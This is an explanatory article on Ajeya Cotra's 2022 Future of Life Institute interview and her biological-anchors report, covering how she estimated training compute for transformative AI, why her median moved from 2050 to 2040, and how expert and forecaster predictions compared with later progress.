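# Ajeya Cotra's 2022 Future of Life Institute interview on forecasting transformative AI

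## The interview and the 2020 report it explains

On 27 October 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The host, Gus Docker, interviewed Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, about when advanced AI would transform the world and the reasoning behind her dates. It was the first of several episodes with her, and the next covered how AI development might end in catastrophe.

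Much of the conversation concerned a report that Cotra wrote between 2019 and 2020. Her method, which she called biological anchors, uses quantities in biology, chiefly the computation that a human brain does, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Cotra released the work on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, with many of its numbers still in flux, and warned readers that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report's median was 2050, meaning that she saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by that year. By the time she spoke to Docker, she had moved her median to about 2040.

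### Transformative AI

Cotra defines transformative AI as any AI system, or collection of systems, able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. She took the factor from the industrial revolution, since growth was roughly 0.1% a year before it and roughly 1% a year after. The economy now grows by 2 to 3% a year, so transformative AI would be able to raise that to 20 or 30%. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, she said that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would instead double every two and a half.

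Cotra defines transformative AI by what the systems could do. She asks when developers will have AI that would cause such growth if they sold it in a free market and people used it wherever it was profitable. If its owners instead used it for military advantage, the full growth would not occur, but the AI would still count as transformative. This makes the forecast harder to score, since ordinary growth alone would not prove it wrong.

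The definition is deliberately loose. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy wanted a name for what mattered to its grant-making, without first having to settle whether it would be one program or many, or whether it would have feelings. But the definition doesn't describe a concrete system whose cost a forecaster could estimate. For the report she therefore used a stand-in, a single trained model that would bring about the tenfold acceleration if it were copied and put to work everywhere.

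Cotra gave Docker two readings of economic history, which differ on how unusual a tenfold jump would be. In the first, humanity has changed its mode of growth once or twice, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and AI could bring another such change. In the second, growth has been accelerating fairly smoothly, the industrial revolution was a period of above-trend growth, and transformative AI would continue that pattern.

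### From the brain to a training run

The method starts from an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, had studied the question at length and arrived at about 10^15 FLOP per second. A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one simple calculation such as adding two numbers. The brain has something like 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra, summarising Carlsmith for Filan, credited each firing with one to ten FLOP. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so computation inside neurons can't change the total much unless each neuron uses more than a thousand times as many FLOP as a synapse. Carlsmith also examined other places where sceptics, impressed by what the brain can do, think it must be doing more computation, and found most of them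 implausible. The estimate is still uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and nearly every later step depends on it directly or indirectly.

Cotra applies the figure to machines on evolutionary grounds. An animal whose brain uses more energy for the same abilities tends to leave fewer descendants, so natural selection favoured energy-efficient brains. Engineers should therefore find it hard to match a brain's abilities with far less computation.

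AI models may well need more computation than the brain. Cotra told Filan that human designs tend to lag behind nature's, and that eyes, for example, are more compact than cameras, resolve more detail and take far fewer resources to make. She guessed that the AI methods of 2020 were about a hundred times less efficient than evolution's. She then divided that by ten, because a transformative model need not do everything a person can, and settled on a model ten times the size of the brain. That means 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second.

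The computer scientist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already forecast AI from the brain's computing power. Forecasters in this tradition estimated that power, projected the fall in computer prices, and looked for the year when hardware that matched it would cost an amount such as $1,000 or $10,000. Their forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early because it left out what it would take to find the right program. A computer as fast as a brain is of little use without the right software, which Moravec and Kurzweil had implicitly assumed people would write.

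She considered that unlikely. AI developers now train their systems: they take a neural network whose internal settings, called parameters, start out random, and adjust them over an enormous number of examples. So she asked what it would cost to train a brain-sized model in this way. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra wrote the cost as a product:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

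F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. The bracketed term is the number of data points needed to set those parameters. Cotra based K and α on theory and existing models. In one worked example she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which means a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times the data. For a transformative neural network, she put P at around 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. H is the horizon length.

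### Horizon length

Horizon length is how long a model must run before it gets one useful signal of how well it did. For a language model guessing the next word, it can be about a second. A program that learns only from winning or losing a ten-minute game gets one signal every ten minutes. For an animal under natural selection, the signal is whether it reproduces, which takes years. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

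Because H is a multiplier, it has an enormous effect on the answer. Cotra gave Docker the example of two training runs, one with feedback every second and one with feedback of the same quality every hour. Models of similar size need about the same number of data points, but each data point in the hourly run requires running the model for an hour instead of a second. The naive guess is therefore that training with hourly feedback takes 3,600 times as much compute.

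Cotra took long horizons seriously in 2020 because she expected that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading, yet it was still much less useful than a person in nearly any language-based job. She expected developers to reach human-like learning efficiency through meta-learning, which means training a model on the task of learning itself. Each data point is then a whole episode of learning something new. If evolution is the guide to how long an episode lasts, the natural unit is a generation, which means months or years.

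She also said developers could get around the problem by having people reward steps that look likely to help later, training the model to imitate experts, or breaking long reasoning into short pieces. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played very well in matches of about 20 minutes, even though its horizon was only about two minutes.

The report works through one full cost estimate, for a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and chose a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. Such a model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 data points, about 6.5 × 10^10. (The printed formula has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but only the parameter count gives her answer.) Multiplying the FLOP per subjective second, the horizon in seconds and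 the number of data points gives roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the training run costs $200 million, which she thought was enough to explain why nobody had trained such a model. With feedback every second, the run would have cost under $60,000.

### The six anchors

Cotra could not settle on a horizon length, so she divided the brain-sized neural network into three anchors, with short, medium and long horizons. She added three more based on other biological quantities. The compute figures below are the medians in her report for training with 2020 methods. The weights, which express how likely she thought each anchor was to be the right one, come from *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the report.

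| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 65% for the three neural network anchors together |
| Genome | Model that runs on as much computation as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes; horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
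| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | (included above) |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | (included above) |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems on the way from the first neurons to humans | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

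The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10^27, to account for how crude 2020 methods were. She then raised the median to 10^28 on the rough efficient-markets argument that if a transformative model cost a million dollars to train, somebody would very probably have trained one already. She told Filan that at $30 billion she no longer had an opinion either way. She gave the anchor little weight because machine learning models had always needed far more experience than people to learn the same task.

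Her case against the genome anchor was similar. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and a mouse's is nearly the same size. If a model with so few parameters could learn the way an animal does, the video game learner would have cost two or three million dollars, and researchers' attempts at such learning should have gone better. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor adds up the computation of every creature in the line of descent since the first neurons, about 10^21 of them alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm. Few people would expect AI researchers to search as blindly as evolution did, so the anchor serves as an estimate for the pessimistic end of the range.

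The estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude, so the weights given to the anchors matter. Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of her critics also criticized them. The median hardly changed when she gave all six anchors equal weight, or when she kept only the neural network anchors. But equal weights considerably changed the probabilities for the next five or ten years, which was awkward for Open Philanthropy because those years mattered most to its decisions.

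### From compute to dates

Nobody could afford the middle of this range in 2020. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, Holden Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of the brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world. Cotra still had to estimate how quickly such a cost would fall and how quickly budgets would grow to meet it.

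Epoch AI summarise the three trends Cotra used. After a fast rise up to 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every two to three years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that this last pace turned out to be much too slow.

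A simplified calculation shows how these fit together. Suppose that in 2025 a developer is willing to spend $1 billion on a training run and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By 2035 the budget has doubled five times, to $32 billion, and the price of computation has halved four times, so the developer can afford about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If better methods also halve the computation required every two and a half years from 2020 on, they cut it 64-fold by 2035, and the run achieves what would have taken 1.3 × 10^31 FLOP with the methods of 2020.

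That covers nearly all of the lifetime anchor's range, which has a weight of 5%, and about half of the range for the short-horizon neural network anchor. If the three neural network anchors split their 65% equally, half of the short-horizon share adds 11 points. The chance that someone can afford to train a transformative model by 2035 is then about 16%. Cotra did this calculation for every year up to 2100, using a full probability distribution for each anchor. The 16% estimate is close to her own figure partly by luck, since it leaves out the low ends of the anchors that require more compute.

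The date when a training run becomes affordable is not necessarily the date when the model exists. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Cotra described brute-force training as one particular route to transformative AI. If it would work, people would have taken either that route or a cheaper one by the time it became affordable, so in this sense the date is an upper bound. She still treated it as a median because, she said, things are difficult and take time, and earlier forecasts of this kind had tended to expect progress too soon. No part of the calculation supports that judgement, and a reader who accepts the upper-bound argument should expect transformative AI earlier than the report does.

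In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra restated the results of her 2020 report as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These were close to her overall view when she wrote the report. She put the probability at 10% by about 2032 and 60% by about 2064. The 2036 date comes from Karnofsky's public estimate in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had relied on that estimate since then, and the 2020 report was partly a test of it.

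Epoch AI reports the model's direct output as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra rounded 2052 down to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could get in the way. She also thought it probably underestimated the chance in the more distant future, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches that didn't depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

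## The dates she gave in 2022 and why her median moved to 2040

Cotra gave Docker three figures in the Future of Life Institute interview: the report's 50% by 2050, its 80% probability that some large machine learning model would be enough for transformative AI, and her own newer median of "more like 2040". The 2050 figure estimates when a training run becomes affordable. It can be compared with her 2040 median for the arrival of transformative AI only because she used affordability as a proxy for arrival.

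The 2040 date came from the two-year update she had posted in August. The update contained a fuller set of dates, which she did not read out.

| Probability of transformative AI | Date in 2020 | Date in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | – | 2036 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. That moved the odds from 0.18 to 0.54, so she was treating what she had learned since 2020 as three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her forecast also became more concentrated, with the climb from 10% to 60% taking 24 years instead of 32. She expected a slow climb above 60%, because if transformative AI still hadn't arrived by 2050, most of her models were probably wrong and she would fall back on simple priors. She called all the numbers volatile and said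 she wouldn't be surprised to move them significantly again.

Readers can easily mistake a median for a date before which nothing will happen. When Stein-Perlman shared the news on another forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022), a reader asked him to put the 15% chance by 2030 in the title so that nobody would think "we're ok until 2040".

### The upper bound and the 80%

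Cotra used the affordability date as her median, although she considered it conceptually an upper bound. Her remarks about the 80% show where the bound is loose and where it is tight.

At the high end of her range, a training run needs nearly as much computation as evolution used. She thought such a run would plausibly work, but that nobody would pay for it because researchers would invent something cleverer first. The date when it becomes affordable could therefore be far too late as an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. At the low end, training needs only a large model and frequent feedback, much like the training of 2022. Breakthroughs are rare and come at random, so a run like this could succeed before the next one, which makes the date when it becomes affordable a fair estimate. As her timelines shortened, she moved more of her probability to the low end. She expected better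 architectures and training methods along the way, but nothing people would look back on as a paradigm shift. If transformative AI had not arrived in 20 or 30 years, she would think it much more likely that a paradigm shift was needed.

The remaining 20% doesn't justify treating the bound as a median, because the calculation already counts almost none of it as transformative AI before 2050. Success by some other route could therefore only make the date earlier.

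### A lower bar

Cotra's median moved mainly because she now thought AI would need to automate less work to be transformative. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research above all. An enormous number of copies would work as scientists, and their discoveries would speed up technology in general. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers. That would make AI progress many times faster, and the resulting better systems could automate the rest of science.

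She gave Docker a deliberately simple example. Suppose that in 2040 human researchers are ten years of work away from transformative AI. If they then get a system that makes AI progress ten times faster, they finish in one year, and the date moves from 2050 to 2041.

This also changes what she was forecasting. A system that automates AI research doesn't by itself make the economy grow by 20 or 30% a year. If a tenfold speed-up follows, the two milestones are about a year apart and the difference hardly matters. If the speed-up is smaller, part of the move from 2050 to 2040 comes from choosing an earlier milestone.

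One commenter on the post doubted the speed-up, arguing that compute is a bottleneck even for many small experiments and that much of the recent progress on benchmarks had come from fairly simple techniques combined with a great deal of compute. If researchers in Cotra's example would spend half of the ten years waiting for experiments to run, making their own work ten times faster would cut the total to five and a half years, and transformative AI would arrive in 2045 or 2046. Another reader accepted that automated researchers could try many small tweaks to existing methods, but thought they would soon use up the easy ones. Cotra thought small tweaks drive most of the field's progress anyway, and she had lowered the bar partly because she had seen machine learning research more closely.

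She also had reasons to think AI research would be among the easier kinds of work to automate. Programmers have put an enormous amount of code online, and technology companies produce more in the normal course of business. They could also record their engineers' keystrokes or generate practice problems with smaller models. Feedback comes quickly because a program either passes or fails its tests. Most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it.

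All this made it less important for a model to learn new skills quickly. That requirement had raised her 2020 estimate of horizon length to several hours, and with it the compute needed for training. A coding model could make up for slow learning by having seen far more code than any human programmer. She still expected AI to eventually learn as efficiently as people, but probably after slower learners had sped up AI research.

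Cotra did not think it now took little compute to train a model that learns quickly. Some people cited EfficientZero, a game-playing system that needed only a couple of hours of experience per game. She replied that it spent those hours learning things a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds, such as that the paddle moves from left to right. A reader thought the comparison unfair because a person has already spent years watching things move. Cotra would have been more impressed by a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play a new one decently in a few hours. She had seen no such model, as her 2020 report had predicted.

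She also now put significant weight on the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much computation as scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain, plus a comparatively small amount of further training. That was less than any of her short-horizon cases had assumed on average. Feedback in her short-horizon anchor typically came about every 32 seconds, compared with about every second for a language model.

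Cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one second cuts the compute needed 32-fold, which is five halvings. The three trends in the 2020 model together double what a developer can achieve about every nine months, so five halvings bring the date forward by a little under four years.

### Money and hardware

In the interview, Cotra gave one more reason for moving her median to 2040. In 2020 she had drawn simple trend lines for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, as if none of them affected the others. By 2022 she expected a loop in which early AI products make money and attract investment, which brings in researchers who improve the hardware and methods. This works only if useful products appear well before transformative AI does. In the post she added that these early systems might do part of the research. She didn't estimate in either place how many years the loop took off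 her forecast.

The post also corrected the starting point for hardware, a change she did not mention to Docker. Her report had assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her three reasons for thinking this was too low. She had used Nvidia's V100 chip as her reference, but its successor, the A100, came out in late 2020 and did two to three times as much per dollar. She had used rental prices, but big companies pay two to three times less. She had also assumed that developers use a third of a chip's theoretical speed, when they were by then getting about half. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5).

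Falling prices alone would take eight years to make up a factor of 9.4, which is 3.2 doublings at 2.5 years each. The correction saves less time than that in the forecast because budgets are also growing and algorithms are improving. With all three trends, developers make up the factor in about two and a half years. This rises to nearly four years from the early 2040s, when budgets in the model reach their ceiling of 1% of GDP. The correction therefore explains a good part of the ten-year move in her median, but well under half.

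It was a one-time change, and she kept the 2.5-year doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* gives similar estimates, from 2.3 years for chips measured at 16-bit precision to almost three years for the top chips. The corrected figure implies about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave a median of 7 × 10^17 for 2024, though the organisers had asked them about retail prices. Hadshar found that both numbers were already wrong by 2023 and that Cotra's was bound to be closer.

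Two developments in the field were smaller reasons for the change. Deep learning had kept improving with scale rather than stalling, but her model already assumed this improvement, so it raised her confidence only modestly. AI had also beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. She was unsure how much weight to give this because her method, which was based on the size of brains, had never predicted what models should be able to do in the next few years.

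She did not cite faster algorithmic progress as a reason, apart from what the loop would add. A reader who had heard that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency doubled every year asked whether she still assumed 2.5 years.

### Reasons to expect it later, and her own biases

Cotra also gave some reasons for longer timelines, which she considered much weaker. Technology companies had lost much of their market value, so a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely. She was also somewhat surprised that companies weren't selling more products built on language models. She had expected products such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Coding tools have since made this point much weaker. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was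 earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

Her remaining reason, which readers disputed, was that training a model of a given size should take more data than her report had assumed. The report assumed that the data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, published in 2022, found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters to make the best use of compute. A model a thousand times larger then needs a thousand times as much data, rather than about 250 times. Since Cotra sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, more data means more compute and a later date. One reader objected that developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a better way could only reduce the compute needed. That is right if a forecast starts from a level of performance and estimates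 the compute needed to reach it. Cotra starts from a model size, so the finding does raise her estimate. But it is odd for a more efficient training method to make a forecast later, and that is a reason to doubt that brain size should determine model size.

She didn't accept everything that people with short timelines believed. She gave only about a 15% chance that transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion to train, and a similar chance that a company worth less than 2% of the biggest technology companies would train it. She also didn't expect researchers to stumble on some deep core of intelligence that would make AI suddenly more capable. One reader thought that the ability to automate AI development was such a core. Cotra answered that coding models already helped researchers a little and would take over increasingly complex parts of the work, perhaps quickly, but without a sudden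 jump.

She described several pressures that might be distorting her judgement. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to revise too little. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and short timelines made her own career choices look better. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, which is what most economists and machine learning researchers would have said. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moves fast. She could not tell how these pressures balanced out. Because of them, her move toward her friends' view is poor evidence that the view is right.

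Because of the new dates, Cotra mainly expected to be more forceful when trying to recruit people to work on AI safety or policy. In theory, the dates were also a reason to move money from other risks to AI, but a shortage of people to find and assess grants was limiting Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk.

### The uneven years

Several readers calculated the probabilities the new dates implied for each period and found the pattern strange. The last two columns of the table below give the chance of transformative AI, assuming it hasn't arrived before the period begins.

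| Period | Points added | Points per year | Chance in the period | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10 | 2.5 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 5 | 1.25 | 6% | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20 | 3.3 | 24% | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15 | 3.75 | 23% | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10 | 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

The yearly chance nearly halves after 2026, triples after 2030 and then drops by about two thirds after 2040. One reader said that if transformative AI hadn't come by 2040, the chance of getting it in the following ten years should be much higher than 20%.

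Cotra granted that the numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more, but she defended the general shape. She argued that spending on large training runs was rising fast because it had started from a low level, and that each year of this growth would add a good deal of probability. The growth couldn't last unless it produced transformative AI. By some point in the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training, further increases would be hard, and the yearly chance of transformative AI would fall. Her critic agreed that growth must slow at some point, but said she could justify so sharp a drop only if she was quite sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. Uncertainty about the timing should spread the decline over many years.

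The critic's argument is stronger, and the boom makes the dip between 2026 and 2030 harder to explain, since Cotra expects rapid growth in those years. Another reader suggested that growth in compute might hit its limits before 2026, which would justify a bump before that date, but this fits badly with the much higher chances after 2030. More likely, 10% by 2026 was too high. Cotra said so when she looked at it again, and was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, though she added that such intuitions change from day to day. Moving it to 2028 removes the dip, and the probability added each year then rises steadily, from a little under two percentage points before 2028 to 2.5, 3.3 and 3.75 in the periods that follow. The median stays at 2040.

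## Her answers to doubts about the forecast

Docker warned Cotra that a median of 2040 would sound unbelievable to many listeners, and he asked how she could check it. She had already described some cruder methods that use almost no information about AI. He raised a survey of machine learning researchers, and then a series of obstacles that might slow or stop the technology.

### Forecasts that ignore the details of AI

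Cotra described biological anchors as closer to an inside view, a forecast based on a fairly detailed model of its subject. An outside view relies on base rates or long trends. Transformative AI has no true base rate because nobody has watched other worlds develop it, but she mentioned two methods that resemble an outside view.

One is to fit a curve to the history of economic growth and extend it. David Roodman and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had written reports on this method. If growth keeps accelerating, the curve can reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose an economy doubles in 25 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first four doublings take about 47 years, and the fifth takes about a year and a half, which is faster growth than transformative AI requires. Infinitely many doublings would take only 50 years, so some limit must apply.

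A curve like this doesn't show what causes the growth. Cotra noted that the growth might come from something other than AI, such as human minds running on computers. The acceleration also hasn't appeared yet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effect of AI on GDP by October 2026.

The other method is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after n failures in a row the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). Cotra's example was a coin that comes up heads ten times. She gave the chance of tails on the next flip as 11/12, but the rule gives 11/12 for heads and 1/12 for tails.

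To cover several years, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

Counted from about 1950, AI research has gone 70 years without success. The chance of success is then 20/91, or 22%, in the next 20 years and 70/141, or 50%, in the next 70.

Cotra said the gap between these simple methods and her own report was not that big. Over 30 years the rule gives 30%, fairly close to her 2020 forecast of 50%. But by 2040 it gives only about 20%, against her newer forecast of 50%. Her detailed model therefore has to supply enough evidence to quadruple the odds, from 1:4 to 1:1.

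The result also depends heavily on what counts as a try. Cotra pointed out that the field had never been so large or so well funded, and suggested a simple upward adjustment for that. If a try is a fixed amount of research instead of a year, and the total amount of research ever done doubles in ten years, the chance of success in those ten years is about 50%. The rule gives no way to choose between the two counts. If one counts in years, the odds have fallen slightly since the interview, whatever AI has learned to do in that time, because the only observation used is that success hasn't come.

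### What researchers expected

Docker cited about 700 machine learning researchers who saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted roughly 4,271 authors from two major machine learning conferences and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. It asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption held up science. Docker left out the cost condition and the assumption about disruption.

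Cotra thought the respondents to the AI Impacts survey hadn't considered the question very hard. She said they gave later dates for automating some single tasks, such as machine learning research, than for automating all tasks, which can't be right. She acknowledged that different, overlapping groups had answered the different questions, and AI Impacts did give each person a random subset of the questions.

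The inconsistency was larger than she told Docker. AI Impacts had also asked when labour would be fully automated, but it left those answers out of the 2059 figure, noting that respondents had answered the same question with much later dates in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the 2022 survey's date for the automation of all occupations as 2164. In the 2023 survey, the dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for all occupations.

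Two similar questions got answers about 70 to 100 years apart, which is a good reason to distrust the survey. But the gap doesn't make 2040 more likely, because the omitted answers gave later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining both questions and showing the range of responses. Combining them would put the researchers' date well after 2059, and Cotra would have had more expert disagreement to explain away.

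Researchers now look far too cautious on at least one question. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of the survey. According to Todd, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematics problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*).

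Experts' forecasts on the larger question were still later than Cotra's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2047.

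Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, and each group gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% date moves to the late 2050s, judging by their 75% date of 2065. The definition is closer to the remote worker in Cotra's 2020 report than to the lower bar she had in mind by 2022, so the panel could expect AGI in the 2050s without contradicting her about automated AI research.

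Docker wondered whether anyone was an expert on this question. Cotra thought not, and repeated Karnofsky's joke that asking machine learning researchers about transformative AI is like asking oil company CEOs to forecast climate change. The people closest to the technology do expect more from it. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI developer Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Staff may know things the public doesn't, but people who expect little of AI are also less likely to work there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may be biased in the same way.

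### Forecasters who were too slow

Cotra also thought machine learning researchers had recently underestimated progress. She cited a contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. As she remembered it, in early 2021 he asked superforecasters and machine learning researchers when AI would score 50% on a test of general knowledge and on a test of mathematics. Their median forecast was around 2026, and AI passed 50% on both in 2022.

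Cotra's account of the contest differs from the original report. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, explains that the contest opened in August 2021 and that professional forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, the mathematics test, and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, they predicted 57.1%, so they expected AI to pass 50% within a year. The result was about 68%. Cotra's date roughly fits only MATH, where they expected a score above 50% in 2025.

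The MATH result came out on the forecasts' target date, so the forecasters would have looked much better if that date had been one day earlier. Progress was somewhat slower than they predicted on another of the four benchmarks, which tests whether image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

Steinhardt argued that the median machine learning researcher would probably have done worse than the forecasters, but there was no separate group of researchers to compare them with. He reasoned that he was more optimistic about progress than most researchers and had still found the MATH forecasts surprisingly high. His inference is reasonable, but Cotra presented it as a finding. *AI forecasting two years in* records that the contest's forecasters did better on MATH in the second year, but that their MMLU forecasts were again far too low.

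The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters predicted hardware prices had a similar outcome. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that only extended the current trend.

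Todd checked a later set of forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone, including him, had expected slower progress than actually occurred. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly.

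There are exceptions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction from 421 forecasters for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, predicting 88% when the best score was 80.9%. They greatly underestimated revenue, predicting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the figure was $30.4 billion. In another tournament, which Open Philanthropy analysed, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute.

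Cotra was right about the direction of the error, and the error mostly persisted. It is less clear how much this supports an early date for transformative AI, because a person can expect rapid gains on tests and still doubt that the tests measure what matters. Among Epoch AI's forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results no better than those who expected it later.

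### Whether present methods are enough

Docker summed up Cotra's view as "a game of scale", and she agreed that this was her main picture, in line with her 80% premise. But whoever looks back will have to judge whether anything counts as a paradigm shift.

Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: pretraining on a mass of existing data, reinforcement learning from rewards for a model's own attempts, more computation when a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. If they count as ordinary improvements, Cotra's premise has held up well so far. If reinforcement learning and the extra computation count as a new paradigm, her premise looks worse but her date doesn't, because the new paradigm arrived within a few years and sped up progress.

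### Regulation and slow experiments

Docker suggested that an AI scientist might need five or seven years to get regulatory approval and collect data before it had any results. Cotra replied that people would mostly apply AI in areas with few rules, such as programming, trading and virtual reality. Some science also needs no new experiments. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, on proteins whose shapes scientists already knew.

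Where experiments are unavoidable, Cotra expected AI systems to use accurate simulations to discard most hypotheses and test the rest in parallel. Drug trials might take as long as they do now, but the drugs entering them would be better. She also expected AI systems acting as engineers to design cheaper and faster robots, and she doubted that physical industry would lag ten years or more behind the digital world.

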